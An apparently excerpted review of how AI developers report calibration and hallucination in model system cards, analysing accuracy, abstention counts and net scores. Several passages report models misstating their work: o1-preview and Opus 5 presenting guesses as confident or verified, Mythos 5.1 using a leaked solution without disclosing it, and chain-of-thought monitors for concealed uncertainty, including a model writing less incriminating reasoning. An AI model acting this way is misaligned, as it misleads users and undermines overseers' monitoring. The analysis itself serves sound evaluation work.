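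The organisers call calibration error an important metric, but they rank models by accuracy. The newest entry, Claude Sonnet 5.5, has an accuracy of 46.1% and no calibration error listed. Artificial Analysis runs a competing leaderboard, the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which uses the 2,158 text-only questions and describes its score only as the percentage of correct answers. The UK AI Security Institute's public version of the test follows Phan and colleagues' prompts and reports both accuracy and calibration error. The model gives its confidence in the same reply as its answer, so anyone who runs this version gets the calibration error without querying the model again.

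## What did OpenAI report after GPT-4?

In its system cards after GPT-4, OpenAI mostly reported how often its models answered correctly and how often they made things up. Readers can learn a good deal from these figures about how readily a model guesses, but they can't calculate its calibration without confidence scores, which the figures don't include. OpenAI also commented on calibration in words, notably when it launched its deep research agent in February 2025. None of the hallucination results described below, the latest from September 2026, includes a calibration plot or error figure like GPT-4's.

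### The first hallucination table

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI (2024) released its *o1 System Card* with the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. The card includes SimpleQA results, seven weeks before the benchmark became public:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | GPT-4o mini | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA accuracy | 38% | 42% | 9% | 7% |
| SimpleQA hallucination rate | 61% | 44% | 90% | 60% |
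| BirthdayFacts hallucination rate | 45% | 32% | 69% | 24% |
| False statements per open-ended answer | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 0.93 |

OpenAI defines the hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated, without saying out of what total. It says SimpleQA measures accuracy "for attempted answers", but attempted answers can't be the total for both rates. Every attempted answer is either right or wrong, so the two rates would add up to 100%, and for o1-mini they add up to 67%.

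In the SimpleQA paper, o1-mini was wrong on 63% of all questions and 89% of those it attempted. The card's 60% is much closer to 63%, so its rates are almost certainly shares of all questions. If so, o1-preview declined about 14% of the questions and GPT-4o about 1%.

The other two tests are harder to interpret. BirthdayFacts asks for people's birthdays and counts wrong guesses. OpenAI gives no accuracy for it, so o1-mini's low rate could mean that it knew more birthdays or declined more often. For the open-ended questions, such as a request for a short biography, OpenAI checked the answers against Wikipedia and counted the false statements. It doesn't give the total number of statements, so a model could score better by writing less.

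OpenAI concludes that the o1 models hallucinate less than their GPT-4o counterparts on these tests, but it had also received anecdotal feedback that they hallucinate more. Its red teamers, who test models for weaknesses, found o1-preview more convincing than GPT-4o in some areas because its answers were more detailed. OpenAI warns that this could lead people to rely more on false answers, a concern it had also raised about GPT-4.

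The SimpleQA rows are a grade 4 disclosure because a reader can calculate the share of declined questions by subtraction. OpenAI published calibration plots for the same four models that October, alongside the benchmark.

### Comparing answers with the model's own reasoning

In the same card, OpenAI describes using GPT-4o to look for deception in o1-preview's replies to about 100,000 artificial prompts. GPT-4o read each reply together with the chain of thought, the reasoning that o1-preview writes before it answers. Deception included overconfident replies, which sounded sure although the reasoning contained doubts, but the search did not compare confidence with accuracy. In one example, o1-preview had to find a word that fitted six clues. Its reasoning moved between "Magic", "Battle" and "Hope" and expressed uncertainty, but its reply presented "Magic" as the answer.

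GPT-4o flagged 811 of 102,443 o1-preview replies as deceptive and classed 18 of those, or 0.02% of the total, as overconfident. This figure is far too low to estimate how often o1-preview was overconfident in the usual sense, because when its reasoning was confident and wrong, there was no hidden doubt to find. Another 572 flagged replies fell into two hallucination categories, and some of those may also have sounded too sure.

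OpenAI reports that the monitor was 92% accurate on a small internal test set. Its false alarm rate on these prompts must have been much lower than 8%, because wrongly flagging 8% of honest replies would have produced about 8,000 flags, ten times the actual number. The number of cases it missed is unknown and can't be worked out from the accuracy figure.

The card also reports how often models chose "Unknown" when that was the right answer. The test uses questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes, that can't be answered from the passage provided. GPT-4o got 97% of these right and o1-preview got 63%. OpenAI notes that o1 was much less likely to select that it didn't know. On SimpleQA, however, o1-preview declined far more questions than GPT-4o did. How often a model says it doesn't know on one test is therefore a poor guide to how often it will on another.

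### Deep research and its "weakness in confidence calibration"

OpenAI's clearest remark about calibration in this period concerns deep research, an agent that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with citations. The launch page, *Introducing deep research* (2025), lists "weakness in confidence calibration, often failing to convey uncertainty accurately" under "Limitations". OpenAI expected this and the product's other problems to improve quickly. The remark is a grade 5 disclosure because it includes no measurement.

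FutureSearch ran its own evaluation of deep research, called overconfidence a major issue, and found that the agent often reported wrong answers confidently. This finding supports OpenAI's remark and concerns the text users read, whereas the GPT-4 plots showed token probabilities. A long report with citations can contain dozens of claims, so a reader has much more to check than in a one-line answer.

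The launch page also shows why a missing calibration figure doesn't mean that nobody measured calibration. Its table for Humanity's Last Exam lists deep research's accuracy, 26.6%, beside those of other models, but has no column for calibration error. The accuracies for GPT-4o, Grok 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 match those in the first version of the exam's paper, which also gave a calibration error for each. OpenAI doesn't say which prompt it used for deep research, but if it used the exam's standard prompt, which asks for a confidence percentage, it had the data to calculate the model's calibration error.

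OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) three weeks later. The section on hallucination describes two safeguards, heavier reliance on search and links to sources, and gives results from a test called PersonQA. It doesn't repeat the remark about calibration. The links may help a reader catch errors, but they don't show which claims the agent was unsure of.

### PersonQA from card to card

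PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test of publicly available facts about people. OpenAI reports that the test covers 18 categories of facts, but doesn't say how many questions it has or how answers are graded. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in April that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details. Outsiders therefore can't rerun PersonQA and ask the model for its confidence, as they can with SimpleQA.

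OpenAI used PersonQA in the deep research card, in the GPT-4.5 card two days later, and in the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* that OpenAI (2025) published in April. The table below assumes that both rates are again out of all questions, so the remainder is the share of questions the model declined or otherwise left unanswered. All figures are in per cent:

| Card | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answered |
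|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | GPT-4o | 50 | 30 | 20 | 63 |
| Deep research | o3-mini | 22 | 15 | 63 | 59 |
| Deep research | deep research | 86 | 13 | 1 | 87 |
| Deep research and GPT-4.5 | o1 | 55 | 20 | 25 | 73 |
| GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | 28 | 52 | 20 | 35 |
| GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.5 | 78 | 19 | 3 | 80 |
| o3 and o4-mini | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 75 |
| o3 and o4-mini | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 64 |
| o3 and o4-mini | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 43 |

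When o3-mini answered a question, it was wrong about 41% of the time, compared with 13% for deep research. The hallucination rate alone, 15% for o3-mini and 13% for deep research, understates this gap because o3-mini left almost two-thirds of the questions unanswered.

Deep research's true error rate was probably even lower. OpenAI found that some answers marked wrong were correct and that the test's information was out of date. For example, the agent might correctly name more of a famous person's children than the answer key listed. This problem is especially likely to affect a model that searches the web, because it can find facts newer than the test.

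The two results for GPT-4o are difficult to reconcile. It answered 80% of the questions in both cards, but its reported accuracy was 50% in the first and 28% in the second, published two days later. The results for o1 are identical in the two cards, which suggests that the test did not change. The second card labels GPT-4o as the most recent public update, so OpenAI may have tested two versions of the model under the same name.

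The figures for o1 also changed between February and April. OpenAI notes that its comparisons use the latest versions of live models, so they may differ slightly from earlier results. The best-known finding in the April card was that o3's hallucination rate was double o1's, which was 16% in that card. Compared with o1's February figure of 20%, o3's rate was about two-thirds higher. Willison found the increase interesting but wasn't sure it deserved dozens of headlines.

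### What o3's numbers reveal about guessing

OpenAI attributes the increase to o3 making more claims overall, both correct and false. The figures fit this. For every 100 questions, o3 answered 92 and o1 answered 63, and o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If the two models knew the same facts and differed only in how readily they guessed, 12 of o3's 29 extra guesses, or 41%, were right.

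On the same assumption, o1 was fairly good at choosing which questions not to answer, since it was right on 75% of those it answered. But the assumption is strong, because o3 may have known some facts that o1 didn't, and may have got wrong some questions that o1 answered correctly.

The conclusion that o3 guessed more than o1 holds however OpenAI defined the hallucination rate. If the rate counted only attempted questions, o3 would have attempted about 88 of every 100 questions and o1 about 56.

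Whether the extra guesses were worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Under the SimpleQA paper's penalty scoring, where a wrong answer costs $p$ points, o3 scores higher than o1 when

$$59 - 33p > 47 - 16p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p < \frac{12}{17} \approx 0.71.$$

If a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds, o1 scores higher than o3, 31 points to 26. Under SimpleQA's F-score, which penalises wrong answers less, o3 scores higher, 61% to 58%, although it was wrong twice as often.

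OpenAI describes the effect as minor on SimpleQA, where o3 scored 49% and o1 47%. But o3's hallucination rate was 51%, so it attempted nearly every question, while o1 left about 9% unanswered. o3 gave about two more right answers per hundred questions than o1, and about seven more wrong ones. These differences are small and based on rounded figures, but they suggest that o3's extra guesses were even less successful on SimpleQA than on PersonQA.

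None of this reveals how confident o3 was. Take two imaginary versions of the model, both with 59 right answers, 33 wrong ones and 8 questions left unanswered:

- The first states 95% confidence in all 92 of its answers. Only 64% of them are right, so it is overconfident by 31 points.
- The second states 90% confidence in 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 33% in the other 42, of which 14 are right. It is almost perfectly calibrated.

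A reader could rely on most of the second model's 90% answers and check the rest, but would get no such help from the first. OpenAI's table would list both models with an accuracy of 0.59 and a hallucination rate of 0.33. The real o3 could resemble either model, or be underconfident.

The PersonQA results in all three cards are therefore grade 4. The calibration errors given earlier for o3 and GPT-5 are grade 3 because they came from outside OpenAI. They don't show what OpenAI disclosed in its own cards for GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss models. Those cards have no grade here, and neither do the cards for GPT-4o and the full version of o1.

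In May 2025 OpenAI also opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a website for safety results. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* quotes the company as saying that system cards share safety metrics at launch, while it would update the hub periodically. OpenAI described the hub's contents as a subset of its safety results, which is another reason not to treat a missing calibration figure as proof that nobody calculated one.

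### Errors that users had flagged

By April 2026 OpenAI was using a different kind of hallucination test. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and measured how often newer models made errors in them. The card reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response, as o3 did.

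The first figure is ambiguous. Taken literally, it means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, which is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because a 23% increase from 81% is about 100%. OpenAI may instead mean that 23% fewer claims were wrong.

On the second reading, a simple example shows how the two figures can fit together. Suppose the older model makes 20 claims per response and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is

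$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64.2\%.$$

Now suppose the newer model's claims are wrong 23% less often, or 3.85% of the time, but it makes 25 of them. The chance of at least one error is then

$$1 - 0.9615^{25} \approx 62.5\%,$$

which is lower by only about 3% in relative terms. The newer model is clearly more accurate per claim, yet someone who needs an entirely correct response is hardly better off.

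This test uses real conversations, which are closer to everyday use than trivia questions. But the way OpenAI chose the conversations favours newer models. If two models are equally accurate but make partly different mistakes, the one whose mistakes users flagged will look worse on those conversations. OpenAI warns that the conversations are not a representative sample of ChatGPT use.

The new results contain less information about calibration than the old tables did, because they omit the number of declined questions and readers can no longer estimate how often a model guesses. An error rate alone receives none of the five grades, for the same reason that an accuracy score doesn't.

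OpenAI kept to this approach for its next models. The contents list of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, has one entry under hallucinations, for cases flagged by users, and no heading for calibration. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added a measure of whether a model repeats the specific error a user had flagged. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model of the previous series, particularly when the models had little time to reason. The card's hallucination section has no calibration plot, calibration error or other comparison of confidence with accuracy.

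### Concealed uncertainty as a form of misalignment

The Astra card does address overconfidence in its alignment section. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' tasks in Codex, its coding agent, and had an automated monitor look for misbehaviour. OpenAI gives overstating confidence as an example of a low-severity problem and tracks "concealed uncertainty" as a category. The monitor raised low-severity flags of all kinds on 19.5% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.6% for Astra, and concealed uncertainty was one of the categories that declined.

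The monitor works much like the 2024 search of o1-preview's replies, but the tasks now come from real work. It checks whether a model reports its doubts, which calibration plots don't show. A coding agent that suspects its fix is incomplete but reports success has misled its user, even if the fix works. But the monitor still doesn't compare confidence with results over many answers. A model that is sincerely certain but often wrong would be badly calibrated, yet it would receive few flags for concealing uncertainty.

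Flags may have declined because Astra hid its doubts less often, or because it wrote fewer of them in its chain of thought, which OpenAI read to judge misalignment in these tasks. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

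## What did Anthropic report, and do counts of unsure answers show calibration?

The honesty chapter of Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 charts how often the model answered obscure questions correctly, incorrectly or not at all. In 2026 the company described similar results as evidence of better calibration. Such counts don't measure calibration, because two models with identical counts can differ by dozens of points in how far their confidence exceeds their accuracy. The counts do show whether a model withholds an answer when nobody has asked how sure it is, which calibration plots leave out.

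### Which cards have an honesty section

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May, lists no section on honesty in its table of contents. The closest entries cover deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether the model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer. The *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, published in August, has no honesty section either, but it was a short supplement about a minor update.

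A contents list doesn't show whether the text includes a calibration figure, so neither document has a grade here. Anthropic's earlier model cards, from Claude 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also have no grade. A card's contents also depend on how the company divides its results between documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 explains that the company's previous five cards had no chapter on general capabilities because it had put those results in launch posts.

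Anthropic researchers measured calibration in 2022, but the factual tests in the Opus 4.5 chapter measure something else.

### Three tests of obscure facts

The tests use three sets of questions. 100Q-Hard is Anthropic's collection of niche questions written by people. SimpleQA Verified is Google's revised version of OpenAI's SimpleQA. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers 42 economically relevant topics in six fields.

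Another Claude model (Claude Sonnet 4 for 100Q-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other two) compared each reply with a reference answer and graded it correct, incorrect or unsure. "Unsure" means that the tested model declined to answer. Doubt expressed alongside an answer therefore doesn't affect the grade, as on the original SimpleQA.

With extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before replying, Opus 4.5 gave more correct answers than any earlier Claude model on all three tests, with a gain of 11 percentage points on SimpleQA Verified. Its share of wrong answers was similar to earlier models' on 100Q-Hard and AA-Omniscience, but tended to be higher on SimpleQA Verified.

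The shares of right, wrong and unsure answers add up to 100%, so a model that gives more right answers and no fewer wrong ones must be declining less. On SimpleQA Verified, if an earlier model had at least 11 points fewer right answers than Opus 4.5 and also fewer wrong ones, Opus 4.5's unsure share must be more than 11 points lower. Opus 4.5 therefore improved by answering more questions, and some of the additional answers were wrong.

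Extended thinking had a similar effect within Opus 4.5. On SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, it raised the number of correct answers and lowered the number of unsure ones. On 100Q-Hard it did not lower the unsure share, and Anthropic concluded that the effect depends on the dataset. Chance may also play a part, because a share near 40% has a standard error of about five points if 100Q-Hard has 100 questions, as its name suggests.

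Thinking for longer could help a model recall a fact, or it could lead the model to guess instead of saying it is unsure. Totals can't separate these effects. Separating them would require comparing answers question by question, to count how many of the replies that were unsure without thinking became right with it and how many became wrong.

Opus 4.5 was much better at detecting when a text lacked the answer. On the ambiguous questions in BBQ, the stereotype benchmark that OpenAI also used, it correctly chose "unknown" 99.7% of the time. On the factual tests, however, Anthropic judged that its models were "still far from removing factual hallucinations" without external tools. It is evidently easier for a model to detect missing information in a short passage than in its own memory.

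The chapter's other test uses questions about things that don't exist, such as a "framework of feminist resonance" credited to Karlyn Kohrs Campbell. One version asks whether she developed it, and another assumes she did and asks how it extends earlier work. Anthropic counts a model as dishonest if it rejects the framework when asked directly but answers the second question as if the framework were real. Opus 4.5 did this least often. But a model that accepts the framework both times passes because it is consistent. The test therefore detects concealed doubt but not sincere overconfidence, which a calibration test would detect.

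### How the score treats a guess

AA-Omniscience turns the counts into a single number, and Anthropic later applied the same scoring to all three tests under the name "net score". With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect and $n$ declined,

$$N = \frac{c - i}{c + i + n}.$$

A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and a declined question scores 0. The average score ranges from −1, if the model gets every question wrong, to 1, if it gets every question right.

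The net score is the SimpleQA paper's penalty scoring with the penalty set at one point, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. This is a clear improvement on plain accuracy, which rewards even wild guesses. The net score also assumes that one right answer makes up for one wrong answer, which may be reasonable for a quiz but not for someone checking a drug dose.

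### Identical counts, different calibration

Suppose three models each face 100 questions and get 40 right and 30 wrong, with 30 unsure. Each scores 0.10, and each is right on 40 of the 70 questions it answers, or 57%. The last column below is how often each would be right if someone made it guess on the 30 questions it declined:

| Model | Stated confidence in every answer | Accuracy of its answers | Accuracy if made to guess on the rest |
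|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 57% | 10% |
| B | 95% | 57% | 10% |
| C | 57% | 57% | 57% |

Models A and B have the same counts, as the two imaginary versions of o3 did, even though Model A is calibrated on the questions it answers and Model B is overconfident by 38 points.

Model C is as well calibrated as Model A, but A declined questions it mostly couldn't answer, while C declined questions more or less at random and would have got about 17 of those 30 right. The counts therefore also can't show whether a model declined the right questions, although they seem to measure this ability.

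Developers could close both gaps with little extra work. The counts already give the accuracy needed to measure calibration, here 57%. If a developer also asked the model for a percentage confidence with each answer and published the average, the difference between that average and the accuracy would be a lower bound on the model's ECE. Asking the model the declined questions again, and telling it to guess, would separate A from C.

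### The case for counting

Counts still have an advantage over stated percentages because they describe how a model responds to ordinary questions. Most chatbot users don't ask for a percentage, so they are more likely to see "I don't know" than "57%". Model B would give its 95% only if asked. Otherwise, a user would get the same right answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess from A and B.

A stated percentage also depends on how the question is asked. OpenAI's o3 stopped giving its lowest confidence scores on easy mathematics problems when Scale AI's researchers asked it to explain those scores. Abstention can depend on wording too, since a prompt that asks for a best guess will discourage it. But a test that uses plain questions at least matches normal use.

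A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not be much help. The constant predictor, for example, leaves the user to check every answer. A model that declines half the questions and gets most of the rest right spares the user some of that checking.

A model that abstains when unsure applies the same confidence cut-off for all its users, and readers can't tell an answer that barely cleared it from one the model was sure of. A doctor and a quiz player would want different cut-offs, and reliable confidence percentages would let each of them choose. Counts of unsure answers are best read as a measure of how a model behaves at its default cut-off, alongside a calibration figure rather than in place of one.

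### Net score as "calibration" in 2026

Anthropic calls calibration a key theme of the honesty tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February. It says an honest model should recognise when it doesn't know something, and it uses the net score as a primary measure. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had the highest net scores on all three factual tests, which Anthropic described as "indicating better calibration than previous models". In April, Anthropic drew the same conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview from its net scores on the same tests.

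The conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can also raise its net score simply by knowing more. Take two more imaginary models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| E | 35 | 0 | 65 | 0.35 |

Model D never answers "unsure", while Model E does so whenever it lacks the correct answer and therefore makes no errors. D still scores higher because it answers twice as many questions correctly.

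A milder version of this happened in June 2026. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 came first on the AA-Omniscience Index, which weighs factual recall against invented facts. It also came first on accuracy. But it ranked only 15th on the "non-hallucination rate", which concerns how often a model declines instead of answering wrongly. That description suggests the formula

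$$\frac{n}{i+n},$$

the share of the questions a model didn't get right on which it declined. Model D would score 0% and Model E 100%. This rate has the opposite weakness, since a model that declined everything would also score 100%. Fable 5's two rankings show that leading on a combined score is compatible with a fairly ordinary record of admitting ignorance.

Comparing one model at different settings gives better evidence, because its stored knowledge stays the same. Anthropic did this by varying how much effort Opus 4.6 spends on reasoning. Higher effort produced more correct answers, but incorrect answers increased by more, so the net score fell. By that measure, the model at higher effort was answering questions it should have declined. The pattern recurred on ECLeKTic, a Google set of questions in 12 languages, where high effort gave the most correct answers but a slightly lower net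 score.

One other test in that chapter could capture doubt expressed alongside an answer. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and tried to get them to make false statements, and raters judged which of two models had replied more honestly. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had the highest win rate against Opus 4.5. Its thinking budget in this test was 64,000 tokens, four times the budget in the chapter's other tests. Anthropic notes that this may confound comparisons with other models.

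By the summer, Anthropic had narrowed its tests of factual hallucination to the public part of AA-Omniscience. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a net score of 0.49. The model's accuracy is 11% higher than that of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, and its hallucination rate is 6% higher. If those are percentage points, Opus 5 declined about 17 fewer questions in every hundred, and its net score rose by 0.05.

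If the two models got the same results on every question that Opus 4.8 answered, about 65% of Opus 5's additional answers were right. Under penalty scoring, where a right answer earns one point, Opus 5 scores higher only if a wrong answer loses less than 11/6 points (about 1.8). Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good should therefore prefer Opus 4.8 on this test.

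The balance was less favourable in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, gives a net score of 0.57. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and had more right and more wrong answers, but its net score was slightly lower, by a difference within the margin of error. Taken at face value, the difference means that the added wrong answers slightly outnumbered the added right ones, so the extra guessing did not improve the net score, even though that score weights right and wrong answers equally.

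None of the honesty sections for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 compares a stated percentage with accuracy. Their factual results are grade 4 disclosures, even when a net score is labeled "calibration". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have no grade here.

The grade applies only to the honesty sections. Elsewhere, the cards for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 cover Humanity's Last Exam, whose standard prompt requires a confidence percentage with every answer.

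### Overconfidence outside the factual tests

Anthropic also reported overconfidence in Opus 5 that the factual tests had not measured. It used Opus 4.8 to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training. The clearest concerning pattern was that Opus 5 stated final answers with more confidence than its reasoning supported. In a puzzle about folding a cube, for example, it reasoned privately that B is the usual answer to this kind of problem and settled on B without a clear view of the diagram. In its reply, it presented B as the result of checking how the diagonals met at the edges. Most such cases involved mathematics. Anthropic calls the number of cases surprising but doesn't report it.

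Anthropic monitored everyday use of the model inside the company and found seriously misleading accounts of how the model had reached an answer in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. Like OpenAI's search of o1-preview's replies, this monitoring measured concealment, not overconfidence in general.

Anthropic lists overconfident and unsupported claims, often followed by "theatrical retractions", among the most relevant themes in its staff's feedback on Opus 5 before release. Outside testers reported much the same. Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the alignment chapter with internal records, and this review found that the draft understated "quantified internal measurements" of Opus 5 making confident claims and later retracting them. Anthropic revised the draft, but the published account of user feedback still has no figure for these retractions.

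The same chapter includes a test called "overconfidence", on which Opus 5 scored almost perfectly. A colleague gives the model a faulty command for an unfamiliar piece of software and asks for something similar. Responses are scored from 1 to 5, and a good response is to read the documentation before running anything. The test is sensible for an agent that can change files or delete data, but it covers only one habit in one setting. The model that did best on it also drew complaints of overconfidence from its early users.

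Anthropic wrote in July that it planned new metrics and scenarios for measuring overconfidence. The honesty section of the Mythos 5.1 card, published less than six weeks later, has no test labeled as measuring overconfidence. Anthropic did include a new test of whether the model discloses using a leaked solution it found in its working files. Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without saying so 70.1% of the time.

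## What did Google, Meta, xAI and the open-weight developers report?

Google, Meta and Microsoft have described methods that depend on a model's confidence, but have not published how well that confidence matches the model's accuracy. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) includes a plot that the company presents as evidence of good calibration, but the plot covers the reward models that score replies during training, not the chat model that people use.

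Google's *Gemini* (2023, covering Gemini 1.0), Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) also contain useful detail. For the remaining models in the table, the evidence comes from two 2026 reviews, one by Hu and colleagues and one by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, which found no calibration metrics. That rules out grade 1, but a document could still contain counts of declined answers or a remark about calibration in words.

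| Model | Date | What the document reports | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | Reward-model scores plotted against human ratings | None for this plot |
| Gemini 1.0 (Google) | December 2023 | How often the model hedges on unanswerable prompts | 4 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | July 2024 | Training to decline unknown questions, with no result | 5 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | Growing share of SimpleQA questions not attempted | 4 |
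| Gemini 1.5, 2.5 and 3 Pro (Google) | 2024–2025 | No calibration metric | Not 1 |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 and V3.2 | 2024–2025 | No calibration metric | Not 1 |
| Llama 4 (Meta), Gemma 3 (Google) | 2025 | No calibration metric | Not 1 |
| Grok 4 and 4.1 (xAI) | 2025 | No calibration metric | Not 1 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba), Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI), OLMo 3 (Ai2) | 2025 | No calibration metric | Not 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 2026 | No calibration metric | Not 1 |

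Neither review covers PaLM 2 or Gemini 2.0, so those two have no grade. Every model in the table except the Gemini and Grok models is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it.

### Llama 2's plot is about the reward model

Meta trained Llama 2's reward models on pairs of replies, so that the reply people preferred would get the higher score. This kind of training depends only on the difference between two scores. In its standard form, a reward model that gives two replies the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ puts the probability that people prefer the first at

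$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

Adding ten points to both scores leaves the difference between them unchanged, so a high score for a reply to one prompt need not mean the same as a high score for a reply to another. Meta wanted to use the scores of single replies to compare successive versions of the chat model, so it had to check that scores were comparable across prompts.

Three annotators rated the quality of each answer on a seven-point scale, and Meta plotted the average reward score against the rating, using separate test sets for helpfulness and safety. Meta concluded that the reward models "overall are well calibrated with our human preference annotations".

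"Well calibrated" here means roughly that replies with higher ratings also get higher scores. Neither axis of the plot shows accuracy. Meta could have used the formula above to test the reward models' calibration in the usual sense. For example, it could have taken all the pairs where a model gives the first reply an 80% chance of being preferred and counted how often people did prefer it. That would still have measured only how well the reward model predicts people's preferences, not whether Llama 2's chat model is right as often as its confidence implies.

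People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to factual accuracy. In Meta's human evaluation, the largest Llama 2 chat model did better than ChatGPT on factual questions, but Meta found that in some cases both answers were correct and annotators had preferred Llama 2's style. Meta warns that the results don't indicate either model's hallucination rate. If raters like confident replies, a reward model can match their ratings closely and still encourage overconfidence.

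Meta uses "calibration" in another sense in the appendix, also about the training signal. Meta added a margin to the reward models' training to push the scores of clearly better and clearly worse replies further apart. The scores then tended to split into two groups near the extremes. Meta suggests more work on "reward calibration" because reinforcement learning methods such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in how rewards are distributed.

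### How Gemini 1.0 used agreement between answers

Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini 1.0 model, scored 90.04% on MMLU, just above the 89.8% that the benchmark's creators give for human experts. To get this score, Google used answer frequency as a measure of confidence:

1. The model answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. If the share of replies that agreed on one answer was above a threshold, Google took that answer.
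3. Otherwise, Google ignored all 32 replies and took the answer the model found most likely without any written reasoning.

Google chose the agreement threshold on a separate set of validation questions. With a threshold of 60%, for example, if 24 of the 32 replies (75%) chose C, the final answer would be C. If the most popular option had only 14 votes (44%), the model's direct answer would be the final answer instead. The full procedure raised accuracy from 84.0% to 90.0%.

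*Gemini* describes this combination as the most accurate of the approaches Google compared, ahead of written reasoning alone and direct answers alone. If the reasoning-only version took the most popular answer, then reasoning was right more often than the direct answer when the replies agreed, and less often when they disagreed. Agreement would then have been a useful sign of which method to trust.

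Choosing the most common answer can improve accuracy even when the level of agreement is poorly calibrated. If replies agree 95% of the time on a group of questions but the most common answer is right only 80% of the time, agreement overstates accuracy by 15 points. Choosing that answer still improves accuracy if the direct answer would be right on only 70% of those questions.

More generally, the procedure uses only the order of the agreement scores. If $s$ is the agreement on a question, $t$ is the threshold and $g$ is any function that always increases, then

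$$s > t \quad \text{exactly when} \quad g(s) > g(t).$$

Squaring every score and the threshold, for instance, would turn 75% agreement into 56% and a 60% threshold into 36%. The final answers and the 90% accuracy would stay the same, but the calibration error could be very different. A developer can therefore build a good system on badly calibrated confidence if it tunes the threshold on questions with known answers. Someone who reads a single confidence score has no such questions to check it against, and needs to know how often answers with that score are right.

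Google could have made a calibration plot based on answer frequency without running the model again. If it used the full MMLU test set, it had about 450,000 replies and an answer key. It only needed to group the questions by how often the replies agreed and count the right answers in each group.

The Gemini document also has results on hedging, by which Google means acknowledging that a prompt is unanswerable. A prompt might contain a false premise, for example, or ask about something that the supplied text doesn't mention. Google compared two versions of Gemini Pro, the second-largest model:

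| Version of Gemini Pro | Inaccurate responses | Accurate hedging on unanswerable prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No training aimed at factuality | 6.7% | 0% |
| Final stage of post-training | 3.8% | 69.3% |

Google says the rate of inaccurate responses halved, though the drop is closer to 43%. The improvement in hedging is much larger, but the table doesn't show how often the model hedged on questions it could have answered. If the hedging test contains only unanswerable prompts, a model that hedged on everything would score 100%. These results only loosely fit grade 4, because Google reports how often the model declines but not how many right and wrong answers it gives on the same prompts.

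### Training Llama 3 to "know what it knows"

In its account of Llama 3, Meta acknowledges that language models tend to be overconfident, even on subjects they know little about. It decided that post-training should teach the model to "know what it knows" instead of adding new facts. Meta built training data for this in six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pre-training data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
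3. Collect several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 grade the answers, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 rate how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to train on.

The passages come from the pre-training data, so the model has already seen the relevant fact. If it keeps getting the question wrong, it probably didn't retain the fact. The rating in the fifth step helps separate wrong answers that sound useful from vague replies, which need less correction.

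The method relies on accurate passages, but Meta notes that pre-training data can be wrong or contradictory. Meta therefore added a limited set of labelled data on sensitive topics where false or conflicting statements are common.

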